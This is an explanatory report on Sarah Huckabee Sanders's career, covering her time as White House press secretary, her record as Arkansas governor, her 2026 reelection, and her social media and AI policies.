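# Sarah Huckabee Sanders: from White House press secretary to governor of Arkansas

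## Campaign work and the White House, 1992 to 2019

Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican, has been governor of Arkansas since January 2023 and won a second term on November 3, 2026. She was President Donald Trump's White House press secretary from 2017 to 2019. Trump endorsed her 2022 campaign for governor, but she later disagreed with him over whether federal law should block state laws on AI.

Her career began in her father's campaigns. Mike Huckabee, who governed Arkansas from 1996 to 2007, ran for the US Senate in 1992 and lost. His campaign had hardly any staff, so Sanders, then about ten, stuffed envelopes, knocked on doors and put up yard signs. By his 2002 reelection race she had a formal job as a field coordinator, organizing volunteers and voter contact. Under President George W. Bush she worked at the US Department of Education as a regional liaison for congressional affairs, a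 go-between for the department and members of Congress. In 2004 she was a field coordinator for Bush's reelection campaign in Ohio.

After that she moved into management. She was national political director of her father's 2008 presidential campaign and then ran Huck PAC, his fundraising committee. She managed John Boozman's 2010 Senate campaign in Arkansas, advised Tim Pawlenty in his 2012 presidential run, and was a senior adviser to Tom Cotton's 2014 Senate campaign. Boozman and Cotton both won. She managed her father's second presidential campaign, in the 2016 race, and after it failed she joined Trump's campaign as a senior adviser in charge of communications for coalitions, which are organized groups of like-minded supporters. Judging by the titles, only that last job was mainly about communications.

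### From deputy to press secretary

The White House press secretary is the president's chief spokesperson and is most visible at formal briefings, taking reporters' questions, usually on television. Press secretaries seldom make the decisions they explain. They find out what the president did and why, often from the president, and tell reporters, whose job is to check it. When an answer turns out to be false, it can be hard to tell whether the press secretary invented it or repeated what someone else had said, and that difficulty recurs in the disputes over Sanders.

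Sanders joined the White House on January 20, 2017 as deputy to the press secretary, Sean Spicer, and gave her first briefing on May 5, while Spicer was away on Naval Reserve duty. Four days later, Trump fired James Comey, the director of the FBI, which was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Sanders, filling in for Spicer, did most of the work of defending the decision, and her performance led to talk of a promotion. On July 21, Spicer announced his resignation, and Anthony Scaramucci, the new communications director, named Sanders press secretary. She was the third woman to hold the post.

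Michigan Public's *Press Secretary Sarah Sanders To Leave The White House* (2019), an NPR report, says that Sanders often had to defend Trump's shifting statements and that her own credibility came into question as a result. Three episodes most shaped the argument over her credibility.

### "Countless members of the FBI"

On the afternoon of May 10, 2017, the day after Trump fired FBI Director James Comey, Sanders spoke with the president and then briefed reporters. She said that Trump, the Justice Department and members of Congress from both parties had lost confidence in Comey, and that "the rank and file of the FBI" had too. When a reporter objected that the vast majority of agents supported Comey, she replied that the White House had "heard from countless members of the FBI that say very different things."

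Robert Mueller, the special counsel appointed a week later, examined the firing as possible obstruction of justice, and his investigators interviewed Sanders on July 3, 2018. The second volume of his report, which the Justice Department released in April 2019, contains two passages on what she told them, and they do not quite match. In the narrative of events, Sanders called her reference to "countless members of the FBI" a "slip of the tongue." In a separate press interview, she had said that rank-and-file agents had lost confidence in Comey. She told the investigators that she made that remark "in the heat of the moment" and, in their paraphrase, that it was not founded on anything. Four pages later, in their legal analysis, Mueller's team combined the two remarks, writing that the evidence did not support the claim about "countless" agents and that Sanders had acknowledged that "her comments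 were not founded on anything."

Many news accounts used the broader wording, and some went further. BuzzFeed News' *Robert Mueller's Secret Memos, Part 3* (2019) states that Sanders admitted to FBI agents that she "lied to the media." Neither passage contains that admission. She conceded that one word was wrong and that a closely related claim had no basis, but not that she had intended to deceive anyone.

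The evidence is heavily against the claim. Andrew McCabe, Comey's deputy, told Trump on the evening of the firing that most people in the FBI felt positively about Comey. Trump had told Comey much the same in January, and Mueller's team found no sign that Trump had heard otherwise before deciding to fire him. The one piece of evidence for the claim is that Trump told McCabe on May 10 that "hundreds" of FBI employees had sent messages supporting the firing. Sanders had talked to Trump just before her briefing and may have picked up the idea from him, but the passages on her interview don't record that explanation. She did tell investigators that Trump praised her performance afterward and corrected nothing.

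In April 2019, Sanders conceded less in public than she had to Mueller's team. She said on Fox News that the word "countless" had been a slip, "but it's not untrue," because a number of current and former agents had agreed with Trump (CNN, 2019). The next morning, George Stephanopoulos of ABC asked her whether the White House had "a culture of lying." According to KSL TV's *Sanders Claims She Didn't Lie, Despite Mueller Finding*, she answered that the comment had not been "a scripted talking point" and added, "I'm sorry I wasn't a robot." The AP reported that she also maintained that many rank-and-file agents had lost confidence in Comey and had contacted the White House to say so.

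Her defense is weakest here. Some people in an agency the size of the FBI probably welcomed the firing, but she was now presenting the rank and file's loss of confidence as true after saying, by the investigators' account, that the claim was unfounded. *Sarah Sanders and the history of press secretary falsehoods* (Rennie, 2019) reported that some critics wanted her gone, but Trump kept her on.

At the same briefing, Sanders said that Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, had decided "on his own" to review Comey's performance and bring his concerns to Trump. This statement drew less attention but arguably mattered more. Trump had told his senior advisers on the morning of May 8 that his decision to fire Comey was final, and he asked Rosenstein for a supporting memorandum later that day. White House lawyers agreed that it was wrong to say the Justice Department had started the process.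 On May 11 Trump told NBC's Lester Holt that he would have fired Comey "regardless of recommendation," and Mueller's team called the original explanation a pretext. Sanders may well have believed that explanation. On the day of the firing, Spicer and the press team had heard in the Oval Office that the reasons were the ones in the Justice Department's letters.

### The Trump Tower statement

On June 9, 2016, Donald Trump Jr. and two other senior figures in his father's campaign met a Russian lawyer at Trump Tower in New York. An email setting up the meeting had promised documents that would incriminate Hillary Clinton. In July 2017, when the New York Times was about to report on the meeting, Trump Jr. issued a statement saying that they had "primarily discussed a program about the adoption of Russian children." The statement did not mention the offer of documents about Clinton.

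The Washington Post reported on July 31 that the president had "personally dictated" Donald Trump Jr.'s statement. The next day Sanders said that the president "certainly didn't dictate" it but had "weighed in, offered suggestions like any father would do." She also said, "There's no inaccuracy in the statement," according to the fuller quotation in the Washington Examiner's *Sanders Won't Defend Her Denial that Trump Dictated Don Jr.'s Statement*.

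Trump's lawyer Jay Sekulow had denied in July that the president played any role in the drafting. Sanders was the first to confirm that he had, according to *A Timeline of Trump Tower Meeting Responses* (2018), from the fact-checking site FactCheck.org. But in January 2018 Sekulow and another Trump lawyer, John Dowd, wrote to Mueller that the president had "dictated a short but accurate response" on his son's behalf. The New York Times published their letter on June 2.

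The Mueller report describes the drafting of the statement, mostly from the recollections of Hope Hicks, a communications adviser. On the flight home from a summit in Germany, Hicks showed Trump a draft in which his son acknowledged expecting information that might help the campaign. Trump thought it revealed too much and told her to say only that the meeting was brief and concerned adoption. Hicks texted a new version to Trump Jr., who inserted the word "primarily."

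Sanders's denial that Trump dictated the statement seems weak, even though his son amended the text. Trump rejected one version and supplied the substance of the next, and his own lawyers used the word "dictated." Her assurance that the statement was accurate holds up no better, since Mueller's team found that the meeting had mainly concerned derogatory information about Clinton and US sanctions on Russia. Adoption came up because Russia had barred Americans from adopting Russian children in retaliation for those sanctions.

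Sanders would not discuss the contradiction. On June 4, 2018, she said that White House staff were "purposely walled off" from the president's outside lawyers and referred reporters to those lawyers. Pressed again the next day, she called herself an "honest person" whose credibility was "probably higher than the media's," according to The Hill's *Sanders*. Mueller's team noted that she had consulted Trump about her August answer before giving it, which bears on how much of the blame is hers, but they did not record what Trump told her.

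### The Acosta video

The dispute over Jim Acosta, CNN's White House correspondent, differs from the other two because the event was filmed. On November 7, 2018, Acosta was questioning Trump at a press conference when an intern reached for his microphone. He held on to it, and they briefly made contact. That night Sanders accused him of "placing his hands on a young woman" and suspended his press credentials "until further notice," according to the South China Morning Post's *Did White House use doctored video to support punishment of CNN journalist*. She also posted a clip on Twitter, writing, "We will not tolerate the inappropriate behavior clearly documented in this video" (Stover, 2018, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

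The clip Sanders posted differed from the broadcast, according to a Washington Post article republished by the Bangor Daily News as *White House shares doctored video to support punishment of journalist Jim Acosta* (2018). In the original footage, Acosta's arm appears to move only in response to the tussle over the microphone, and he says, "Pardon me, ma'am." In the posted version, his arm comes down fast, like a chop, and the words are missing.

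The New York Times matched her clip to one that Paul Joseph Watson had already put online. Watson, who contributed to the far-right conspiracy site Infowars, called the charge that he had altered it a "brazen lie." According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Sarah Sanders tweeted 'doctored' video of Jim Acosta*, he said he had downloaded an animated image from the conservative site Daily Wire, zoomed in and saved it as a video, which might have made it "look a tiny bit different." His explanation could be true. Animated images normally have no sound, which would explain the missing words, and converting one to video can disturb the timing. If he was telling the truth, the distortion was an accident, but the clip was still poor evidence of how Acosta had behaved.

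Nobody showed that the White House edited the video. Rafael Shimunov, whose side-by-side comparison went viral, accused it of doing so but then withdrew the accusation, saying that Sanders had only shared someone else's version, the Daily Dot reported. The fair complaint is that she used a clip from an Infowars contributor to justify punishing a reporter when the full broadcast was available. *Fact-checking distorted video Sarah Sanders used* (Tobias, 2018) called her tweet misleading, and the White House News Photographers Association said it was "appalled."

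Sanders stood by the suspension. She was right that there had been contact, which the New York Times described as "brief" and "benign." But her phrase "placing his hands on" suggests that Acosta started the contact, and the footage shows the intern reaching for a microphone he was already holding.

### The end of the daily briefing

While reporters were disputing Sanders's answers, the White House was holding fewer briefings. Briefings had once been daily, but their monthly average in 2018 was the lowest of any year since televised briefings became routine under President Bill Clinton, according to New York Times figures cited by the Columbia Journalism Review. The White House held five briefings in the last four months of that year, and Sanders also took fewer questions at each one, according to The Hill's *MLK weekend marks longest span without a press briefing in Trump presidency* (2019).

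The gaps between Sanders's briefings then lengthened. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sarah Sanders ends longest gap between press briefings in recent history* (2019), she held none for 41 days after the briefing of December 18, 2018, a record at the time. She gave one in late January and waited 42 days before the next, on March 11. That March briefing was still the most recent when Trump announced her departure 94 days later. She stood at the lectern once in between, in late April, but CJR did not count that as a formal briefing.

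The administration gave more than one reason for holding fewer briefings. In the summer of 2018 Sanders told Good Morning America that Trump was "more accessible to the press than any president before him" and that her staff answered questions every day in meetings, in interviews, by email and by phone. At other times aides cited conflicts with the president's schedule. In January 2019 Trump gave his own reason, that the press treated Sanders unfairly, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Under Sanders' tenure, White House breaks record for longest stretch*. His reason fits poorly with hers, since she was saying that briefings had become less necessary and he was describing something closer to a penalty for bad coverage.

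The claim about access was partly true. Trump did talk to reporters often, and Sanders remained reachable to some extent. An ABC News report carried by WEIS Radio, *White House sets record for longest span with no press briefings*, describes an afternoon in January 2019 when she repeatedly left her office to take questions from reporters packed into the West Wing hallway. But hallway exchanges favor the reporters who can fit in, and the public can't watch them.

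Former press secretaries objected on principle to the decline of daily briefings. Mike McCurry, Clinton's press secretary during the Ken Starr investigation, said in WGBH's *No longer daily White House press briefings fade* (2018) that on some days he would happily have thrown his briefing book at the wall, but he went out to the lectern anyway because he regarded it as "sort of a democratic duty." Another former Clinton press secretary told Stevenson (2019), in *100 days of silence*, that the administration had "abdicated its responsibility." On the eve of the hundredth day without a briefing, CNN's media newsletter (2019) made the more practical argument that questions were going unanswered and that other government agencies could take the White House's silence as permission to shut out reporters too.

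Trump announced on June 13, 2019 that Sanders would leave at the end of the month, and thanked her "for a job well done." At a White House event that day, she called the position "the honor of a lifetime" and said she had loved every minute, "even the hard minutes." Stephanie Grisham succeeded her at the start of July.

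## Election as governor and the record in office

After leaving the White House, Sanders became a Fox News contributor in September 2019 and wrote a memoir, *Speaking for Myself*, which was a New York Times bestseller. On January 25, 2021, she announced that she was running for governor of Arkansas. Trump endorsed her the next day, calling her "a warrior."

Lieutenant Governor Tim Griffin and Attorney General Leslie Rutledge gave up their bids for the Republican nomination for governor, endorsed Sanders and ran successfully for other statewide offices. By mid-July 2021 she had raised more than $9 million, a record for an Arkansas governor's race. An article in Arkansas Law Notes that October questioned whether she met the state constitution's seven-year residency requirement, but she stayed on the ballot and won at least 70% of the primary vote in every county. During the campaign, she pledged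 never to impose mask or vaccine mandates and said she would not support exceptions for rape and incest in anti-abortion legislation.

On November 8, 2022, Sanders beat the Democrat, Chris Jones, by 62.96% to 35.20%. She carried Crittenden County, which has a Black majority, by a single vote. Her father had been the last Republican candidate for governor to win there, in 1998. When she took office on January 10, 2023, she became the first woman to govern Arkansas and the first in any state to hold a governorship her father had held.

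That day she banned the word "Latinx" from official use in state government. In October 2023 she ordered terms such as "birth-giver" removed from state documents, an order the American Civil Liberties Union criticized. In her first months in office, she focused mainly on schools.

### The LEARNS Act

Sanders signed the LEARNS Act on March 8, 2023, less than two months into her term. It changed how Arkansas pays teachers, what they may teach and where families can spend public education money.

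The law raised starting teacher pay from $36,000 to $50,000 and required that teachers earn at least $2,000 more in the 2023–24 school year. It also abolished the state's minimum schedule of raises for experience and qualifications. The pay gap between new and veteran teachers therefore narrowed, because new teachers earned up to $14,000 more while the law guaranteed those already earning $50,000 only $2,000 more. A new Merit Teacher Incentive Fund pays performance bonuses of up to $10,000 a year. The law also removed some job protection by repealing the Teacher Fair Dismissal Act, which left teachers with a right to notice and a hearing before the school board.

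The most disputed part is the Education Freedom Accounts. A family that opts out of public school can receive up to 90% of the state's annual funding per student and spend it on private school tuition, homeschooling and other education expenses. The state widened eligibility over three years, opening the program to all K–12 students in 2025–26. Participating schools must give state-approved tests each year and submit to random audits of their accounts. The act also removed the limit on the number of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and loosened the cap on transfers between districts.

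The act also requires schools to screen young children's reading, and third graders who fall short of the reading standard must repeat the year. The state sends literacy coaches to schools it has rated D or F. The act bans "indoctrination" and critical race theory, an academic approach that treats racism as built into laws and institutions. It also bars teaching about sexual orientation or gender identity before fifth grade.

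### The case for the law and the case against it

Supporters argue that well-off families could always leave a school that was failing their child, and that the accounts give other families the same option. Sanders made this argument in her State of the State address on April 8, 2026 (Arkansas Governor's Office, *Governor Sanders Delivers State of the State Address*, 2026). She introduced Kevin, a high school senior from the small town of Tillar who had struggled in his assigned school. His family could not have afforded private school before LEARNS, but he had moved to a Christian school two years earlier and was now training as a welder. She also called the act the largest investment in public schools in Arkansas history.

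Tippi McCullough, a Democratic leader in the legislature, conceded that some of the bill was admirable. But she predicted that it would "dismantle and defund our public schools" through vouchers, and that its benefits would not reach the students who needed them most. A public school that loses a few students from each class loses their funding, but it still has to heat the building and run the buses.

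The program's effect on the state budget depends largely on who uses the accounts. If each account is worth the full 90%, a child who leaves public school costs the state 10% less than before, while a child who was already in private school or learning at home used to cost the state nothing and now costs it 90%. The program would then save money only if more than nine in ten participants would otherwise have gone to public school. That seems unlikely for a program open to everyone, including families who were already outside the public schools. Supporters can reply that saving money was never the main purpose, but the program has to compete with public schools for the same state revenue.

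Opponents tried to put the law to a vote. Citizens for Arkansas Public Education and Students had roughly 55 days to collect signatures equal to 6% of the votes cast in the last governor's race, with a minimum share from each of at least 50 counties. By the July 31, 2023, deadline, it was about 500 short of the 54,422 signatures it needed. The law stood, but the failed petition is poor evidence of how voters would have decided.

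Some rural residents feared that LEARNS would lead to school closures. The immediate threat to the Marvell-Elaine district, in the Mississippi Delta, came from an older law, which Sanders's father, Mike Huckabee, had signed in 2004. It required districts with fewer than 350 students to merge with others, and Marvell-Elaine was due to do so. Sanders signed a bill in 2023 that removed the requirement. LEARNS also helped the district stay open by authorizing a $200,000 contract that put an outside education foundation in charge, though the district lost some local control.

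### Enrollment, cost and results

Use of the accounts has grown quickly. In the April address, Sanders put the number of students at about 44,000. In November, Robert Enlow, who runs the school-choice advocacy group EdChoice, said her next budget would cover more than 50,000. Enlow also cited a University of Arkansas report, according to Newsroom America's *Sanders' Balanced Budget Draws Praise From Education, Health and Water Groups* (2026). He said the researchers found that participation more than tripled in 2025–26 and that homeschool enrollment rose by more than 380%. A jump that large in the first year of universal eligibility probably came mostly from families who were already homeschooling, and these families add the most to the program's cost.

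Sanders's November budget proposal includes $70 million for the accounts, which cannot be their full cost. Even at $6,000 each, accounts for 50,000 students would cost $300 million a year, and $70 million would provide only $1,400 per student. Enlow described the $70 million as money the state had already allocated and would now build into its regular budget.

In the same University of Arkansas report, account students scored at the 62nd percentile in math and the 66th in reading on national tests, again according to Enlow. These scores are reassuring about the quality of their schooling, but they do not show that the accounts improved it, because some of these students were probably doing well in private schools before the state began paying. Measuring the accounts' effect would require the students' earlier scores or a comparison with similar children who stayed in public school.

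The most prominent claims of success for the public schools come from the governor herself. Sanders said in April that reading scores had risen in every grade but one and that 2,700 more children were now reading proficiently. She also said the state's schools had climbed from 43rd to 36th in the country, but did not name the ranking. She credited LEARNS with all 2,700, which her figures do not fully support because she did not estimate how many children would have improved anyway. She said only 35% of children could read at grade level when she took office, but did not give the current percentage. A rise in almost every grade is still a good sign, and the literacy coaches and screening are a plausible cause.

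Her figures on teachers relate more directly to the law's aims. According to the Arkansas Governor's Office, the merit fund had paid $30 million to more than 7,000 educators in three years, an average of about $4,300 each. Sanders also cited a national survey in which 89% of Arkansas teachers said they were satisfied with their jobs, the highest share of any state.

### Taxes and spending

By Sanders's count, she and the legislature had cut the state income tax by 20% in three years and returned more than $1 billion to taxpayers. In the April address she promised to call a special session for a fourth cut, of 0.2 percentage points, to bring the total reduction to 25%. It appears to have passed, since her finance secretary, Jim Hudson, said in November that rates had fallen by over 25% since 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Sanders Presents $6.97 Billion Balanced Budget Boosting Education,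 Medicaid and Public Safety* (2026). Sanders can answer the usual objection that such cuts favor people with higher incomes by pointing to the end of the state's grocery tax, which fell hardest on the poor. The other usual objection is that the cuts leave less for services. Arkansas had a $655 million surplus last fiscal year, so they have not yet caused a shortfall, but the pressure may come later. Southwest Arkansas Radio's *Lawmakers Complete Budget Review Process Ahead of 2027 Legislative Session* reported that legislators were already weighing the rising costs of education and health care.

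Sanders says that efficiency makes room for both the tax cuts and her priorities. She told legislators in April that her Arkansas Forward program had identified at least $300 million in savings and that agencies were working to put them into effect. The examples she gave came to only about $9 million in total, from unused phone and fax lines, a web application, and contracts with child welfare providers. She also asked for more money for schools, raises for police and corrections officers, and the 10:33 Initiative, which assigns advocates to help people in poverty find work and housing and leave public assistance.

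### The lectern and public records

In June 2023 the governor's office bought a custom-made lectern for $19,029.25, which became the best-known controversy of her first term. The seller was Beckett Events, a Virginia company run by a political consultant and lobbyist. State auditors found that the lectern itself had cost $11,575. A "consulting fee" added $2,500 and a travel case $2,200, and the rest went on shipping, delivery and card charges. Similar models were on sale for $7,500 or less, and an Arkansas dealer had quoted a staff member $800 to $1,500 for portable podiums. The state Republican Party reimbursed the office, but only several days after someone filed a public records request for the purchasing documents. An assistant had also been told to add the words "to be reimbursed" to the original invoice, and did not date the note. Sanders denied any impropriety, welcomed the audit and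 said that the lectern's custom height and other features explained the price. Prosecutors brought no charges. The price was high for what she got, but the undated note is harder to defend, because the invoice doesn't show when the office decided that the party should pay.

Sanders also proposed closing some of the governor's records to the public. After objections, she signed a law that restricts access to information about her security detail and her travel. She said the limits would protect her and her family. That is a reasonable ground for withholding a security team's movements, at least before a trip, but travel records also show how a governor spends public money. The law made that spending harder to check when her office's spending was already in dispute.

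### Re-election in 2026

Trump endorsed Sanders for a second term in November 2025. Earlier that year, his administration had denied her request for a major disaster declaration after the storms of March 14–15. Trump approved it on May 13, after she and the state's members of Congress appealed.

Sanders had no opponent in the 2026 Republican primary. In the general election she faced Fred Love, a Democratic state senator from the Little Rock area, and Colt Shelby, a Libertarian farmer. Forecasters rated the seat safe, although a Hendrix College poll in August had her leading Love by only 45% to 40%. By October her lead in the college's poll was 19 points. The Associated Press called the race for her at 10:40 p.m. Eastern time on November 3, according to its report *Republican Sarah Huckabee Sanders wins reelection for governor in Arkansas* (2026).

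| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Huckabee Sanders | Republican | 477,996 | 53.82% |
| Fred Love | Democratic | 343,057 | 38.63% |
| Colt Shelby | Libertarian | 67,025 | 7.55% |

Sanders won comfortably, but her lead over the Democrat fell from 28 points in 2022 to 15. She received about 93,000 fewer votes than four years earlier, while the total vote fell by only about 19,000, so lower turnout explains little of that drop.

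This is probably partly because 2026 was a harder year for Republicans. Senator Tom Cotton, on the same ballot, won only slightly more votes than Sanders (481,495 in the certified results in Newsroom America's *Sanders Declares Arkansas Congressional Election Results*, 2026). But Love received about 34,000 fewer votes than Cotton's Democratic opponent, and Shelby did far better than the third candidate in the Senate race. Some voters who wanted neither Sanders nor a Democrat seem to have chosen Shelby. He carried his home county, Franklin, by 45.73% to 41.36% in the unofficial count reported in Winger's *Arkansas Libertarian Gubernatorial Nominee Carried His Home County* (2026). No third-party candidate for governor had won an Arkansas county since 1896.

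Three days after winning a second term, Sanders presented a $6.97 billion budget. It would add $150 million for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and $20 million for early childhood education, alongside the $70 million for Education Freedom Accounts. She also wants to use $200 million of past surpluses to support Medicaid and $50 million for the state's water plan. She said she was confident that the state could cut taxes again. Her office described the budget as a 3.94% increase, but the dollar amounts that Newsroom America reported work out to about 4.7%.

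The legislature takes up the budget in its regular session, which begins in January 2027. Republicans lost their supermajority in the state House in November 2026 (DeMillo and Moore, 2026, *Arkansas Advocate's Andrew DeMillo breaks down the 2026 election results*). Many Arkansas spending bills need a three-quarters vote in each chamber, so Sanders will probably need some Democratic support to pass them.

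## How technology and AI entered her agenda

Sanders came to technology policy through children's use of social media. She signed the Social Media Safety Act in 2023, and in 2024 she campaigned to get phones out of schools. She turned to AI in June 2024, focusing at first on how state agencies should use it. In 2025 she signed laws on how people and companies may use it.

### The Social Media Safety Act

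The Social Media Safety Act, or Act 689, barred social media companies from giving an Arkansas minor an account without a parent's express consent. Companies had to hire an outside vendor to check the age of anyone in the state who wanted an account, including adults. The vendor could ask for government ID or use another "commercially reasonable" method, such as estimating age from a face or voice. The act included no procedure for identifying a child's parents or confirming their consent.

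The law also exempted much of social media. An exemption for businesses with revenue under $100 million a year excluded Parler, Gab and Truth Social, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas in *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025). Another, for certain technology companies that earn less than a quarter of their revenue from social media, excluded YouTube. Services limited to gaming content and those offering career development were also exempt. So were services where users simply follow or subscribe to others, unless they let people make "short video clips of dancing, voice-overs, or other acts of entertainment," a description that fits TikTok.

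NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Snap, X, Pinterest and Google, sued over the act. It argued mainly that age checks burdened everyone's access to lawful speech without being tailored to the harms minors face, and that the act's definitions were too unclear for companies to know whether it covered them (*NetChoice v. Griffin*, 2023). Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the act on August 31, 2023, the day before it was due to take effect, and struck it down permanently on March 31, 2025.

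The state's defense rested on the dangers to children. It cited an FBI warning about "sextortion," in which predators posing as girls obtain explicit images from teenage boys and then demand money. NetChoice could point to the many controls parents already have on phones, home routers, browsers and the platforms. The state's expert replied that many parents don't know about these tools or can't use them, and that children find ways around them.

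Brooks's opinion cites the US surgeon general's finding that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health. But the act's coverage depended partly on the kind of content a service carried, so he treated it as a content-based restriction on speech. Such a law survives only if the state shows that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Brooks held that the act was not narrowly tailored because it "simply impedes access to content writ large," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge*. He also found it unconstitutionally vague.

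The state's expert was probably right about parents. The exemptions are harder to defend, because a child who needed permission to join Instagram could still have opened a YouTube account without it.

### Haidt's book and the school phone ban

With the act blocked, Sanders sent every other governor a copy of *The Anxious Generation* in May 2024. In the book, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. In an accompanying letter, she asked the governors to act against social media and screen addiction, according to Biles in *Governor Huckabee Sanders Against Big Tech*. Biles also quotes Michael Toscano, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, who urged her to try again with a reworked Social Media Safety Act or an outright ban for children under 16.

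She started with schools. That summer she launched a pilot program that paid for pouches to lock up students' phones, and in December she toured Arkansas schools with Haidt. On February 20, 2025, she signed the Bell to Bell, No Cell Act, which bans phones, smart watches and other personal devices throughout the school day. The ban was less open to legal challenge than the Social Media Safety Act, because schools have wide authority over what students do in class and the ban does not restrict adults.

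### The 2025 social media laws

Sanders then announced two more social media bills, both of which she had called for in her 2025 State of the State address. According to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Announces New Social Media Protections*, the first would let parents sue if a child attempted or died by suicide after exposure to "toxic material" on social media. The second would amend the Social Media Safety Act to fix the problems that had kept it from taking effect. Among other changes, the amended act would cover more platforms but protect only children under 16, instead of all minors.

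The lawsuit bill became Act 901, which was broader than her office's summary of the proposal. It barred platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know will cause a user to buy illegal drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. Brooks blocked it on December 15, 2025. He found that it prohibited "a substantial amount of protected speech" relative to its legitimate uses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

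The amendments became Act 900. Platforms would have to pause notifications to children between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless a parent changed the setting, and put children's accounts on the most protective privacy and safety settings available. They would also have to give parents a dashboard showing their child's use, avoid practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors," and audit their products every quarter for signs of addiction.

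Brooks blocked Act 900 on April 20, 2026. According to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026), he concluded that platforms would have to silence notifications for everyone in Arkansas without an age-verified account, and that the parental override made the rule useless anyway. He wrote that parents worried about sleep already had a free solution: "taking devices away at night." He also found the ban on addictive practices too vague, partly because a company could be liable without intending any harm.

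His point about the override seems too harsh. A default that parents can override restricts speech less than a fixed rule, and many families never change their settings. The breadth of the notification rule is the more serious problem. The state answers that notifications go only to people with accounts, but that doesn't help adults with accounts who have never proved their age.

### The appeals

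Attorney General Tim Griffin is defending all three laws before the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arkansas. The court has combined the cases. His office's *Defendants-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026), filed on August 10 in the Act 900 case, makes several arguments that do not depend on how dangerous social media is.

They argue first that NetChoice should not be allowed to assert children's rights, because its members profit from keeping children online. They also argue that NetChoice did not do the analysis required for a "facial" challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of one use of it. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in another NetChoice case, that courts must consider the full range of a law's applications in such a challenge. The state has a recent precedent on this point from the Eighth Circuit, which will decide its appeal. In July 2026 that court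 reversed the same district court for skipping this analysis in a case about an Arkansas library law.

The state reads "to evoke" in the provision on addictive practices as requiring a purpose, so a platform would be liable only if it set out to cause addiction. That reading would answer much of the vagueness objection, though it would make the law harder to enforce. The state did not contest the ruling against the parents' dashboard.

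The state's brief quotes acknowledgments in internal Meta documents that teenagers want help limiting their time on social media and often lack the willpower to do it alone. It also repeatedly quotes Meta's AI chatbot on the harms of social media, as though the company had conceded the point. The chatbot quotes are weaker evidence because a chatbot's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and are not company policy.

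TechFreedom, a technology policy group that filed a brief in the Act 689 appeal, disputes the evidence of harm but says the law would fail even if social media were as risky as Arkansas claims. It argues that minors spend time on these platforms because they find speech there that interests them, and that speech can't be regulated just because it holds their attention. This argument is stronger against Act 689, which put an age check in front of everything on a platform, than against a rule about when platforms may send notifications.

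Courts elsewhere have recently moved toward Arkansas's position. NetChoice won early rulings in California, Mississippi and Utah, but on June 18, 2026, a divided Sixth Circuit panel sided with Ohio, which requires parental consent for social media users under 16. The panel held that NetChoice was the wrong party to assert children's rights and had not proved the law unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit then rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law limiting social media access for under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

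Neither decision binds the Eighth Circuit, but Arkansas's chances look better than they did when Brooks first ruled. Even if the state won on NetChoice's standing or on the facial challenge, that would not establish that the laws are constitutional, and platforms could still contest particular uses of them. The appeals were still pending in late October, when NetChoice again argued that the laws violate the First Amendment (MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court*, 2026). By then, more than three years after Sanders signed the first of the three laws, the courts had not let the state enforce any of them against NetChoice's members.

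### The AI Center of Excellence

In June 2024, Sanders launched her first AI initiative, the AI Center of Excellence. This working group, under the state's chief data officer, Robert McGough, was to recommend policies for the "ethical, effective, and safe use of AI" in state agencies, on issues such as bias, privacy, accuracy and who owns what an AI system produces. Sanders said that Arkansas "can't get caught flat-footed" and that AI could improve services and hold down costs "with appropriate guardrails," according to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Governor Sanders Launches AI Working Group*.

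The group would also evaluate two pilot projects. One would use AI against unemployment insurance fraud, and the other would try to reduce the number of released prisoners who reoffend. Sanders gave the group a year, which she could extend, and asked for an initial report by December 15, 2024.

On February 7, 2025, Sanders received a report from the Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence recommending policies and programs for adopting AI across state government. She said that the state had to weigh AI's benefits to government against its misuse and that she looked forward to reviewing the recommendations, according to the Arkansas Department of Shared Administrative Services' *Governor Sanders Receives Report from Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence* (2025). The center produced two more reports dated September 2025, so it evidently continued past its first year.

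The Arkansas AI & Analytics Center of Excellence's *AI in Arkansas* (2025) deals with government effectiveness. The center proposed AI assistants to draft letters and summarize case files for state employees, and a single online portal where residents could get help with forms. It also proposed using AI to look for signs of fraud and error in Medicaid, unemployment insurance, tax returns and SNAP, the federal food assistance program.

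The case for using AI in SNAP is mostly financial. Starting in federal fiscal year 2028, states with payment error rates of 6% or higher will have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs. Arkansas's rate was 9.56% in fiscal 2024. The center suggested that AI could check eligibility documents faster, spot inconsistencies between applications and help caseworkers avoid mistakes. That is plausible, but the center didn't estimate how far the error rate would fall. Neither September report includes results from the two pilot projects, which would have been the obvious evidence.

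The other report, also titled *AI in Arkansas* (2025), deals with safety, security and trust. The center recommended that the state:

- appoint a chief AI officer to lead its policy on AI;
- evaluate AI systems with the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose voluntary guide helps organizations identify, measure and reduce the risks of AI;
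- publish an inventory of the AI systems that agencies use, with plain-language explanations for residents;
- train all state employees in using AI;
- work with the Arkansas National Guard on AI and cybersecurity.

The center attached a draft state policy that would require agencies to get approval before acquiring an AI system and to test it for bias and accuracy. Employees could not enter confidential information without permission, and a person would have to make the final review of any decision that materially affects someone, such as one about benefits. Human review is especially important if the state uses AI to look for fraud, because a family could lose its food assistance over a false alarm.

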